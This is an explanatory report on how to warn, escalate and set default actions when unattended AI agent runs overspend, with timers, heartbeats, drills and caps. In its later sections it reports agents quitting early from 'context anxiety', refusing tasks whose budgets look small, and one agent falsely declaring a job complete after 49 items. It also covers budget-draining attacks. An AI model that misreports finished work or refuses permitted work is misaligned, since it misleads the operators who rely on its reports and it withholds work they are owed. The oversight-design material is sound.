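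The software can repeat the whole list up to nine times, after which it stops sending notifications and leaves the incident with the last person. PagerTree, a similar service, marks an alert as "dropped" once it has used up all its repeats and reassignments (*Escalation Policies*). One of GitLab's support teams publishes its settings, which repeat the list five times and leave every automatic action for unhandled incidents off.

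This would be risky for an agent that is still spending money. Suppose the list contains the supervisor and the deputy, with five minutes for each. One pass takes ten minutes, so even with nine repeats, escalation lasts only 100 minutes. If the warning is sent at 02:40, escalation ends at 04:20, more than seven hours before the Friday run's money is gone. Spacing out the later passes would help, but only a default action covers the case where nobody ever answers.

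### Setting the timers backwards from noon

The timers should start from the moment of exhaustion, because that is the only time in the procedure that the company can't choose. The lead-time rule then gives the latest time to start calling the deputy. If *E* is the moment of exhaustion, *m* is the margin as before, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are now the deputy's times to notice, decide and act, it is

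*L* = *E* − (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *m*)

The Friday run exhausts its budget at 12:00, and the default action starts at 11:30 to leave a 30-minute margin. A deputy who has never seen the run might need 30 minutes to decide, compared with the supervisor's 20, and acting takes another ten, so the deputy has to acknowledge the warning by 10:50. Escalation has to start by 10:20 to allow half an hour to reach them.

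Since the loop costs $100 an hour, there is a good reason to start much earlier than that. A timetable for the night might look like this:

| Time | Step if nobody has acknowledged the warning | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| 02:40 | Push notification and text message to the supervisor, banner on the dashboard | $933 |
| 02:45 | Phone call to the supervisor | $925 |
| 02:55 | Another call to the supervisor | $908 |
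| 03:05 | Phone call to the deputy | $892 |
| 03:15 | Another call to the deputy | $875 |
| 07:00 | Calls to both | $500 |
| 10:20 | Last round of calls to both | $167 |
| 11:30 | Default action: pause the run | $50 |

If neither has answered by 03:25, neither is likely to answer before morning. Pausing the run at that point would leave about $858 instead of $50. For a run that is safe to stop, the company could therefore set a much earlier default time, provided the warning states it.

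The software also has to recalculate the timetable whenever the spending rate changes. If the loop doubled its rate at 04:00, the remaining $800 would last only until 08:00. The last calls to the deputy would have to start by 06:20, and the pause would move to 07:30.

Sometimes a warning leaves too little time for all the steps. In the $1,000-an-hour loop, the burn-rate trigger goes off 57 minutes before the money runs out, but the margin, the decision and the action take an hour even if the supervisor notices the warning instantly. In that case, it makes sense for the software to pause the run immediately and then call someone to decide whether it should continue.

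### When a warning can wait until morning

A warning can wait until morning if that leaves enough time for the whole procedure and the run does little harm overnight. The Friday run meets the first condition, because a supervisor who gets up at 08:00 has 2 hours and 20 minutes before the last calls to the deputy have to start.

It probably fails the second test, because the loop wastes $533 from 02:40 to 08:00. If the same loop had started at 07:30, waiting until 08:00 would have wasted only $50, and few companies would wake someone for that. A company could set a price for a night-time call, say $200, and make the call only when waiting would waste more. The calculation should include only waste. If a run spends quickly because it is working quickly, a night's delay may cost nothing as long as the budget lasts.

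The price of a call shouldn't be the only consideration, because a run that is sending wrong invoices may do harm by morning beyond the cost of its tokens, and a client may be waiting for the result.

While the software holds a warning back, it should keep checking the forecast and send the warning early if the margin disappears. It also has to start the timers when it sends the warning. If it only adds an email to the supervisor's morning inbox, the procedure again depends on one person noticing one message.

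### Acknowledged and then forgotten

Suppose the supervisor answers the call at 02:45, presses the key and falls asleep again. The acknowledgement stops the calls, so the deputy never hears about the loop. This is worse than if the supervisor had slept through the call, because the deputy would then have been called.

On-call services deal with this by putting a time limit on acknowledgements. Spike's *Acknowledge timeout* describes a setting that reopens an acknowledged incident if nobody resolves it in time, for example because the responder got pulled into other work. incident.io's *Repeating acknowledged escalations* describes a similar feature that starts again with the first person on the list. If the shift has changed since the first page, the person now on duty gets the call. The timer can also restart whenever someone posts an update, so it doesn't interrupt people who are working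 on the problem.

Incident.io can repeat a call at intervals from five minutes to four days, and stops after seven days. The longest interval is twice the planned length of the Friday run. A better interval is 30 minutes, the time the supervisor needs to decide and act. The next call would then come at 03:15.

Snoozing also needs a limit, because incident.io's repeat timer doesn't run while an escalation is snoozed. On the Friday run, neither an acknowledgement nor a snooze should hold back the 10:20 calls if the loop is still running. The 11:30 pause should depend on the state of the run and whether someone has chosen to let it continue. If an acknowledgement alone could cancel the pause, a supervisor could press a key, fall asleep and leave the run without its last protection.

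### How firefighters and nurses pass alarms on

Firefighters wear a motion alarm, called a personal alert safety system (PASS), that warns the wearer before it warns everyone else. *Distress Alert Signals from Personal Alert Safety Systems Devices Do Not Trigger a Physiological Response* (Adams, 2001) reports that the device gives a pre-alert after 20 seconds without movement, which the wearer can cancel by moving, and sounds a full alarm at 30 seconds. *Development of Laboratory Test Methods for RF-Based Electronic Safety Equipment* (Puls, Young and colleagues) describes versions that also alert a base station by radio.

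The pre-alert lets a firefighter who is standing still prevent a false alarm just by moving. Moving is also better evidence that the firefighter is all right than pressing a button, because an unconscious person can't move. For an agent run, the equivalent of moving is a burn rate that has returned to normal.

In practice, crews often ignore the full alarm. Adams, a Florida fire officer, got replies from 32 firefighters and chief officers in ten departments around his own county. Of these, 28 had seen an alarm go off without anyone treating it as urgent, and 26 had seen one that didn't change how the crew worked. Most had devices they had to switch on by hand, and 62% of those people called the device a nuisance. The sample was small and local, and "false alarm" meant different things to different respondents. But Fire Engineering's *National Fire Fighter Near-Miss Reporting System* also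 describes alarms that go off so often that people ignore them. False alarms therefore weaken an escalation to a second person just as they weaken the original warning.

PASS alarms can also be hard to hear or locate. *PASS Sound Muffle Tests Using A Structural Firefighter Protective Ensemble Method* (Lawson, 2009) found that the body and clothing of a person lying on the floor could make the alarm about 19 decibels quieter. EHS Today's *Pass Alarm Signals Fail at High Temperatures* reports that investigators at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) warned that heat could make the sound indistinguishable from background noise. NIOSH's *Career Fire Fighter Dies during Fire-Fighting Operations at a Multi-family Residential Structure* describes a fatal fire in Massachusetts in which several firefighters heard the alarm but couldn't tell where it came from. Similarly,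 a deputy who gets a call about "a run" without its name wouldn't know which run to check.

Hospitals can escalate within seconds because another nurse is already in the building. *Implementation and experience of an innovative smart patient care system* describes a ward where an alarm goes to the nurse responsible for the patient, and then to the nursing station if nobody responds within 20 seconds. Nurses sometimes handed their work phone to a colleague before a task that needed full concentration. The researchers thought this practical but would have preferred a button that formally transferred responsibility. A supervisor could use a similar button to make the deputy responsible before boarding a flight.

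Another option is to keep alerting one person at a time. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* describes software that picks one nurse for each alert, waits a set time for an acknowledgement, and then passes the alert to the next-ranked nurse. The software also tracks each nurse's availability and workload. This design seems closer to what an agent's supervisor needs, since there is no equivalent of a nursing station overnight.

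The list can rank people who are away from work by how soon they could act. *Comprehensive assessment of cryogenic storage risk and quality management concerns* advises fertility clinics, which store frozen samples in tanks that can fail at night. The on-call person should ideally respond within 15 to 60 minutes, and clinics often call the people who live closest first. If someone lives an hour away, the samples may be damaged by the time they arrive. Similarly, a deputy for an agent run who keeps a laptop at home can act sooner than one who has to go to the office.

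### Why a group message can leave nobody responsible

When a company sends the warning to everyone at once to save time, each person may assume that somebody else will deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

Suppose a supervisor who gets a call by name answers 60% of the time. If the same warning goes to a group of ten and each member responds only 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them responds is

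1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The group is then less reliable than the one person. If each member responded 20% of the time, the chance that someone would respond would be 89%, and the group would be more reliable. In this example, the two are equally reliable when each member responds about 9% of the time. A company could tell whether a group is above or below that point by checking how often anyone answers messages sent to the group.

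PagerDuty warns that notifying too many people at once can make it unclear who owns an incident. It limits each rule to five or 50 people or schedules, depending on the customer's plan. Nurses interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* also hoped their hospitals would clearly assign responsibility for alarms, so that each person would know their role.

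More than one person may also respond. If two supervisors each add $500 without telling the other, the loop gets another ten hours instead of five. When there isn't time to call people one after another, the software can call the supervisor and the deputy at the same time, assign the warning to whoever acknowledges it first, and tell the other who has taken it. The group channel is still useful for updates, such as a note that the deputy has paused the run.

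### Requests that expire on agent platforms

Agent platforms face the same problem when an agent asks for approval and nobody answers. By default, the platform described in protolabsai's *Runbook — Budget Alerts* rejects a request after 30 minutes without an answer. Under the runbook, operators should then review the request, restart it by hand if it was legitimate, and tell the operations team about the missed escalation.

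Rejecting an unanswered request is a cautious default for a risky action, but its effect on a budget depends on what the agent asked for. If the agent in the Friday run asked for another $500 at 02:40 and the request expired at 03:10, the company would save the $500, but the loop would still have $883 left to spend. There therefore needs to be a separate rule for what happens to the run when a request for more money expires.

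A fixed 30-minute expiry is also too short for a request that arrives at night and can wait until 10:20, and too long for a loop that will empty the budget in 20 minutes. Calculating the expiry from the time left before exhaustion avoids both problems. The operations team should hear about the request before it expires, while an answer can still change the result.

Strobes' *Configuring AI Alerts*, the documentation for its agent platform, describes email and Slack alerts for an approval or a request for human input that has waited too long. Each rule sends one alert per breach, and rules of these two kinds then stay inactive until someone edits them. As with the AWS budget alerts, a company would have to connect these alerts to an on-call service that keeps trying until someone answers.

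### An alarm system that failed silently

All these timers depend on the warning program. If it stops, the supervisor's dashboard shows no warnings, just as it does when nothing is wrong.

This happened to the operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, on 14 August 2003. The blackout that followed affected eight US states and Ontario and cost $6 billion or more by some estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructed the afternoon:

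| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrived, and soon afterwards the alarm software stalled |
| 14:41 | The server running it failed, and the stalled software moved to the backup server |
| 14:54 | The backup server failed too |
| 15:05 | A major power line touched a tree and shut down |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restarted the main server, but the alarms stayed frozen |
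| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines touched trees and shut down |
| 15:42 | An operator told the computer staff that the alarms weren't working |
| About 16:06 | The cascade of failures began |

The system paged the computer staff when each server failed, but the staff didn't tell the operators. After the restart, diagnostics showed that every expected program was running. The staff took this to mean that the alarms worked and didn't check with the control room.

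The operators had several clues that their alarm software had failed. At 14:32, a neighbouring company called about a line that had briefly shut down. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. Charts in the control room kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid reading, but apparently no one noticed the flat lines. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, calculates that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the software.

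A similar lapse occurred at the regional coordinator responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy. An analyst there switched off a monitoring program's automatic schedule to fix a fault. After the repair, the analyst forgot to switch the schedule back on and went to lunch. Someone muting a budget meter during maintenance could easily make the same mistake unless the mute expired automatically.

Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to respond to the first line failure before the next two. They wouldn't have kept the trees off the lines, and the investigators found other causes, including FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system.

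### Heartbeats

FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for the failure of its own alarm software, although it could have been set up with one. Such an alarm usually relies on a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report. A separate program, the watchdog, raises an alarm when the signal stops. The firefighter's motion alarm works on the same principle, sounding when the firefighter stops moving.

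If the budget meter sends a heartbeat every five minutes and the watchdog reacts after three missed heartbeats, a failure can go undetected for up to 15 minutes. The Friday loop would spend $25 in that time and the $1,000-an-hour loop $250. The lead-time calculation should count these 15 minutes as part of the delay before the warning goes out.

A heartbeat is more useful if it tests the program's work. One that shows only that the program is running would have missed FirstEnergy's problem after the restart at 15:08. Every few minutes, software can send a small artificial charge through the meter, which should trigger a test warning. The watchdog checks that the test warning arrives, without passing it on to a person. To catch a frozen reading, the watchdog can also compare the balance with the record of calls. If an agent has made 50 paid calls and the balance hasn't changed, something is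 wrong with the meter.

The watchdog needs a list of the runs that should be sending heartbeats, or it won't detect a run that never started. Fire departments similarly use roll calls to detect missing firefighters, but these can fail too. NIOSH describes a fire in which two firefighters died side by side in a basement. The first roll call identified one of them as missing, but the officers didn't realise the other was missing until the third roll call, more than 50 minutes after the first man's mayday.

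The watchdog should alert the supervisor as well as the people who maintain the software. The alert should name the runs that are no longer protected, so the supervisor can check them by hand or pause them. The watchdog also needs its own machine and its own route to a phone, so that it doesn't fail for the same reason as the meter.

### Drills with a staged overrun

A company can stage an overrun to test whether a real person will wake up, understand the message and still have a working password, since a watchdog can't check this. A harmless program spends a budget of perhaps $5 at several times its planned rate, with a hard cap in case something goes wrong. The warning looks real until the supervisor has chosen a response, and then the software reveals that it was a drill.

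The software should record the time of each stage, from sending the warning to the change in the run. If the phone rings at 02:45 and the supervisor acknowledges at 02:47 but can't log in until 03:20, most of the delay comes from logging in, which a louder ringtone won't fix. Some drills should leave out the supervisor to test whether the call reaches the deputy. Others should freeze the meter while its program keeps running, to recreate the failure of 2003. People should also practice their responses. FireRescue1 suggests that firefighters rehearse resetting their motion alarms before and after the full alarm begins.

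Every drill is a false alarm to the supervisor, so supervisors who get too many will learn to ignore real warnings. They should agree to the programme and the hours it covers without knowing the dates. A few drills are enough to find an expired login, but it takes many more to measure the miss rate.

If the true miss rate is *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* drills is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

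*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drills without a miss | True miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss in 60 drills raises the limit from about 5% to just under 8%.

Comparing two designs takes even more drills. Suppose a company wants to know whether adding a phone call lowers the miss rate from 30% to 10%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two miss rates and *p̄* as their average, the number of drills needed for each design is

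*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This comes to about 62 drills per design, or 124 in total. Ten supervisors doing one drill a week each would need about 12 weeks. To detect a smaller improvement, from 30% to 20%, the company would need 294 drills per design, which would take the same ten people more than a year.

These calculations assume that the drills are independent. Sixty drills with one supervisor who keeps a phone by the bed are little evidence of how a colleague who leaves it in the kitchen would respond, so a company should spread its drills across everyone who may have to respond. It should also count night-time drills separately, because a company that runs 50 drills in the afternoon and ten at night could pass them all and still be missing a quarter of its warnings at night.

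## What the agent does while it waits for an answer

The Friday run's default action is to pause at 11:30. A company also has to choose what the run does before then, while the software is still trying to reach someone by phone.

### Five default actions

Suppose the warning goes out at 02:40, the deputy is unreachable and the supervisor sleeps until 07:00. The software can't be certain that the run is stuck. Repeated errors suggest a loop, but an agent may also spend $100 an hour because it has reached a part of the job that involves a lot of reading. Each default action has a different cost in the two cases:

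| Default action | Wasted by 07:00 if the agent is looping | Delay by 07:00 if it is working well |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | $433 | None |
| Slow down to $25 an hour | $108 | 3 h 15 min |
| Switch to a model at a fifth of the price | $87 | Depends on the model |
| Finish the current step and pause | The cost of the step | Up to 4 h 20 min |
| Stop at once | Almost nothing | 4 h 20 min, plus 50 min of work to repeat |

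The 50 minutes in the last row is the time since the last checkpoint, at 01:50. If the agent finishes the step first, the software can save a new checkpoint.

Switching to a cheaper model reduces the waste but won't repair a broken tool. The new model also has to read the whole history at the full input price, because it can't use the old model's cache. Cheaper models can vary a lot in how well they do the work. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on ten models on large, repetitive jobs, such as judging how well millions of products matched shoppers' searches. On a scale from 0 for uninformative answers to 1 for perfect ones, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.42 at an average of $29 a run. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.39 for 81 cents, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored only 0.05 for 22 cents. These models did the whole job themselves, and taking over halfway may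 be harder. A company should therefore try the substitute on its own work before automating the switch.

Finishing the current step is usually the best way to pause, if the step is short. A step that starts a six-hour database job could still be running in the morning, so the software also needs a time limit for finishing the step. Stopping at once makes more sense when the agent's actions are doing damage, such as sending wrong invoices.

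### Pause or continue at 02:40

Let *p* be the probability that the agent is looping, *r* the burn rate, *V* the cost of an hour's delay to good work and *T* the time until someone answers. Continuing wastes *rT* if the agent is looping, so its expected loss is *prT*. Pausing costs *VT* if the agent is working well, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*VT*. The delay from a loop doesn't count against pausing, because a looping agent makes no progress anyway. Pausing is better when

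*prT* > (1 − *p*)*VT*

which simplifies to

*p* > *V* / (*V* + *r*)

The length of the wait cancels out, so the software doesn't need to know when the supervisor will wake up. At $100 an hour, the result depends on the cost of delay:

| Cost of an hour's delay | Pause if the probability of a loop is above |
|---|---|
| $5 | 5% |
| $25 | 20% |
| $100 | 50% |
| $400 | 80% |

A company can estimate *p* from its record of past warnings. In the section on false alarms, 16% of the example detector's warnings were true. This is just below the 20% needed to justify a pause at $25 an hour, so without other evidence the run should continue. A warning from the improved detector, with 65% true warnings, would justify a pause. On the Friday run, 130 identical errors since 02:00 make the probability of a loop much higher than either figure.

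Whether to pause also depends on how fast the agent spends money. At $1,000 an hour and the same cost of delay, a 2.4% probability that it is stuck in a loop is enough to justify pausing.

The cost of delay is the hardest number to estimate, and it can vary from hour to hour. If a job would finish on Sunday at 18:00 and nobody needs it before Monday morning, a pause of 4 hours 20 minutes costs nothing, so even a small chance of a loop justifies it. If the same pause would make the company miss a deadline with a $5,000 penalty, the delay costs about $1,150 an hour on average, and the pause is justified only if the probability of a loop exceeds 92%.

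In this calculation, slowing down is never better than both continuing and pausing. An agent running at a quarter of full speed produces a quarter of the waste of continuing and three quarters of the delay of pausing, so its expected loss always lies between the two. Slowing down can still be worthwhile if the extra time makes it clear whether the agent is making progress, or if customers depend on the run and a slow answer is better than none.

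The software should keep following the escalation timetable during a pause. If the deputy answers at 03:05, the pause delays good work by only 25 minutes.

### Saving the work and closing outside actions

A pause is safe only if the run can continue from it. AWS recommends that long-running agents pause after planning, after gathering information and after each major phase. At each pause, the software saves the run's state as a checkpoint, and a person or program evaluates the progress before deciding whether to continue, change or end the run. If nobody answers a warning late at night, the default action can then use a recent checkpoint.

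Saving the state and closing outside actions can also cost money. If the software lets ordinary work use the last dollar, there is nothing left for either. The reserve should be at least

*Q* = *nc* + *g* + *u*

where *n* is the number of model calls that may be in progress, *c* is the highest cost of one call, *g* is the cost of saving the work and *u* is the cost of closing outside actions. Suppose the Friday run has one call in progress that could cost $7, needs $3 to write a summary of unfinished work, and needs up to $25 to finish moving the current batch of supplier records. The reserve is then $35. The default action at 11:30 leaves about $50, which is enough.

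A run with many agents needs a much larger reserve. With 64 agents and calls of up to $3 each, the calls in progress alone could cost $192. Once the balance falls to the reserve, the software should allow only the steps needed to save and close.

Stopping can do serious harm if the agent is halfway through changing a system that people are using. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, review agents that help operate networks and cloud services. They point out that installing a new network configuration can cause temporary disruptions, so finding one is only part of the problem. An agent that runs out of money after updating three of ten routers might leave the network in a state nobody planned.

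The default for such work should be to continue to the next safe point or restore the previous settings. If ordinary software can restore them, the rollback will work even after the model budget runs out. If only the agent can do it, the company should reserve enough budget for the rollback before the agent makes the first change.

### What products do at the limit

Settings called budgets or limits can have very different effects. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a spend alert sends a notification but lets requests continue, while a hard limit makes further requests fail. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes monthly spending limits that also block requests. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a cap that instead pauses a single run on its hosted agent service.

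| Control | What happens at the limit | How work can continue | Possible overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | A notification goes out | It never stopped | No limit |
| OpenAI hard limit | Requests fail | Someone raises or removes the limit, or a new month begins | A small amount while the limit takes effect |
| Anthropic monthly limit | Requests fail | Someone raises the limit, or a new month begins | At least the last request |
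| Anthropic session budget | The session pauses and keeps its files and history | Someone raises or removes the cap | One request per parallel agent |
| Docker budget | The run stops | A developer edits the configuration | The turn in progress |

Anthropic's limits allow a small overrun because the cost of a request is counted only afterwards, as Anthropic explains on its support site.

The hosted session comes closest of these to a safe default action. While paused at its cap, it accepts the results of tools that had already started but refuses new work. The record of what the agent did can therefore be complete, but the agent can't make another model call to clean up. To keep a reserve for cleanup, the agent has to stop its other work before it reaches the cap.

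*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), in Anthropic's developer cookbook, gives a worked example of a research agent with a deliberately low cap of 10 cents. The agent paused at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls and before it had written anything. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed without a new instruction and finished its report at a total cost of $1.83. The developer has to set a cap when starting the session, because Anthropic doesn't allow one to be added later.

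Automatic restarts can undo a cap. Docker's budget covers one session, so if a company's scheduler restarts every failed job in a new session, an agent stuck in a loop gets the full budget again each time. Monthly limits have a similar weakness. If the agent hits the limit on 30 September and its software keeps retrying, it can start spending again on 1 October.

The name of a setting can also be misleading. A forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes OpenAI's description of an earlier "monthly budget" for projects, which sent alerts but let requests continue. A company can test its own limit by setting it to a few dollars and letting a harmless run reach it.

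### Why a hard cap doesn't replace a warning

After the accounting agent's $50,000 loop, Churchill argued that only a hard cap would have helped. A cap works even when an agent is making four calls a second and everyone is asleep, because nobody has to notice the problem first. Every unattended run that can safely stop should probably have one.

But a cap takes effect only after the money is spent. With a $1,200 cap, the Friday loop still wastes $1,000 by noon, whereas a supervisor who pauses it at 02:40 limits the waste to $67.

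A lower cap would limit the waste but interrupt more healthy runs. Suppose healthy runs have a median cost of $900 and vary as much as Smékal's short programming tasks did. A $900 cap would interrupt half of them, a $1,200 cap about 16%, a $1,500 cap about 4% and an $1,800 cap about 1%. The company would need a cap of twice the median cost to let nearly all healthy runs finish, and a run stuck in a loop could then waste most of that money. Early warnings let the company choose the higher cap and still catch many loops before they reach it.

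A token cap can end a run before the agent delivers its work, as happened in an experiment by Sonthalia and colleagues. Each of their 60 runs had ten hours and 5 million tokens, with cached input counting for less and output for more. The software ended 21 runs that used up their tokens, and eight of those had not delivered the required file of answers. The agents had tools for checking the remaining budget and had been told that the software would stop them.

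The researchers then repeated those 21 runs without the forced stop. In some cases, the results were much better:

| Agent and task | Average score with the cap | Average score with reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, judging search results | 0.20 | 0.27 |

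The tasks use different scores, so only the two columns in each row are comparable. Guessing would score 0.5 on the detection task.

Most runs still did poorly when they had more money. Of the 60 runs, 48 had scored clearly below what the same model achieved when it answered each item separately, and the reruns reduced that number only to 47. The reruns also started over instead of continuing the earlier attempts, so some of the changes could be luck. A cap stops both runs that need another hour and runs that would waste it, but a supervisor who looks at the progress can sometimes tell them apart.

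An agent can also fail while spending little. One agent in the study read the first 49 of several million items, answered those and declared the job complete with 99% of its budget left. Neither a cap nor a budget warning would detect that failure.

A cap that pauses the run loses less work, but a person or program still has to decide whether to raise the cap. Avilla describes an automatic message that goes out once when a session reaches its cap, so that a supervising program can decide. If the message goes to a person instead, they can miss it like any other budget warning. The main benefit of the pause is that the company loses time instead of tokens when someone misses a warning.

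### What agents do when told their remaining budget

Some products tell the agent how much of its budget is left, in the hope that it will plan better. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) with agents that answered difficult questions by searching the web. After each tool result, software added a count of the searches and page visits used and remaining. The researchers ran three models on three tests each, and accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

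Some of these gains are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The software also gave the agent advice on how to use its tools at different budget levels, so the improvement may not come from the numbers alone.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one test show how the information changed its spending:

| Limit for each tool | Told what remained? | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
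| 10 calls | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 10 calls | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |
| 100 calls | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |

An agent that was told its budget was about as accurate with a small budget as an uninformed agent with a large one, and it cost 31% less. But when both had the same ten-call limit, the informed agent spent more. Telling an agent its budget can therefore make it use more of that budget, which is good if the extra work is useful.

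Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a similar countdown for longer work. The developer sets a token budget, and the model receives a running count of the tokens left so that it can summarise its findings before they run out. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may exceed it to finish an action. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task, do much less of it or stop early. Anthropic advises measuring the token usage of similar tasks first, and starting with a budget that would cover 99% of them.

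Models can also stop early when they have plenty of room. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete near what it treated as the end of its context window. Developers call this behaviour context anxiety, though the name isn't evidence of a feeling. Fortune (2025) reported that Cognition's remedy was to enable a million-token window but cap use at 200,000 tokens.

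*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, and checked their written reasoning for statements that the task exceeded their capacity. Giving up for this reason accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. When such statements appeared, accuracy was 15% lower and correct solutions took 54% more tokens.

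Igbinedion and colleagues attribute this partly to poor estimates, because the models overestimated their token use by 24% in these cases and underestimated it by 19% in the others. But the models gave these estimates after finishing. A model that had just written that a task was too long might well give a high number, so the figures don't prove that the overestimate came first.

The problem hasn't disappeared in newer models. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) tested models that could compact their own history. When told to consider compacting only at 85% of the available context, Kimi first compacted at a median of 84%. Without that instruction, Kimi first compacted at 29% and Opus at 16%. Early compaction isn't always wasteful. In one comparison, Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer input tokens when it chose the timing itself. However, a shorter history can omit something the agent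 needs later.

By contrast, Lin and colleagues' agents usually underestimated how much they would spend. An agent can make either error, depending on the model and the task, and one that judges its budget accurately can still spend it badly. In one of Sonthalia and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.6 Sol planned in its reasoning to monitor the budget, but then started a script that made thousands of paid calls and soon used up the money.

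It therefore makes sense to tell the agent its budget minus the reserve, and to enforce the real cap separately. On the Friday run, the agent would be told it has $1,165, and the software would hold back the last $35. If the agent starts to rush or refuses the task, the supervisor can see that in its output and raise the stated budget.

### Keeping the meter, cap and warning outside the agent

The agent's countdown can't serve as the meter because it doesn't track all the tokens the provider charges for. Anthropic's task budget counts each new token once and leaves out the history resent with each request. In the 100-step run from the first section, the countdown would fall by about 100,000 tokens while the provider charged for about 5 million. The company's software also can't read the countdown, because the provider's responses don't include it.

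A separate program can check actual spending before each call, so the limit holds whatever the agent has written about its own budget. Anthropic describes a gateway, a server that sits between developers and the model and looks up the developer's cap and spending when a request arrives. If the developer is over the cap, the gateway refuses the request and marks the refusal as one that software shouldn't retry.

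The warning should also work when the agent can't run. Suppose a company uses a model to write its budget warnings and pays for it from the same account as the agent. Once the account reaches its hard limit, the provider also refuses requests to write warnings, so none go out. A fixed template sent through a separate messaging service avoids this.

The cap also has to cover every way the run can spend money. A spending limit on Anthropic's default workspace may not count or stop usage from its hosted agent sessions, but the organisation's overall limit does apply to them. A company that set only the workspace limit might wrongly think it had a hard cap.

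The agent shouldn't be able to change its own limits, so any key that can change them should stay off the machine where its tools run. Bilal and colleagues similarly propose execution budgets and checks that an agent can't bypass. Their review found much less evidence for agents that change systems than for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, so this is still more a design principle than a tested result.

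### Attacks that use up a budget

Someone may cause an overrun deliberately. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its list for language-model applications. The entry covers attacks that make an application use a model excessively, either to run up the bill or to make the service unavailable.

An attacker could flood a company's public agent with long requests, or set up web pages that keep sending a research agent to more pages. The company can limit each user's requests and block the pages. If the attacker has a stolen key, the company has to cancel it.

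A monthly cap limits the loss but may still allow a large one. The thief in the earlier Google example spent about $125,000 an hour. At that rate, spending would reach Anthropic's highest standard monthly cap of $200,000 in about an hour and a half.

The cap can also help an attacker who wants to stop the company's work. If all projects share one hard limit, using it up in one project makes requests fail in the others. OpenAI lets customers give each project a lower limit than the whole organisation's, which can confine the damage to one project.

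A budget warning can therefore also indicate a security problem, especially when the spending doesn't match the agent's activity. If the software pauses the Friday run and the account keeps spending $100 an hour, something else is using the money. Billing data may take hours to show this, but the provider's errors can give an earlier clue. Anthropic refuses requests and returns a specific error code when an account's usage grows too sharply. A legitimate batch job can cause the same error, so it warrants investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

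The supervisor should find out where the calls are coming from before adding money. Otherwise, the $500 meant to finish the supplier migration could go to the attacker.
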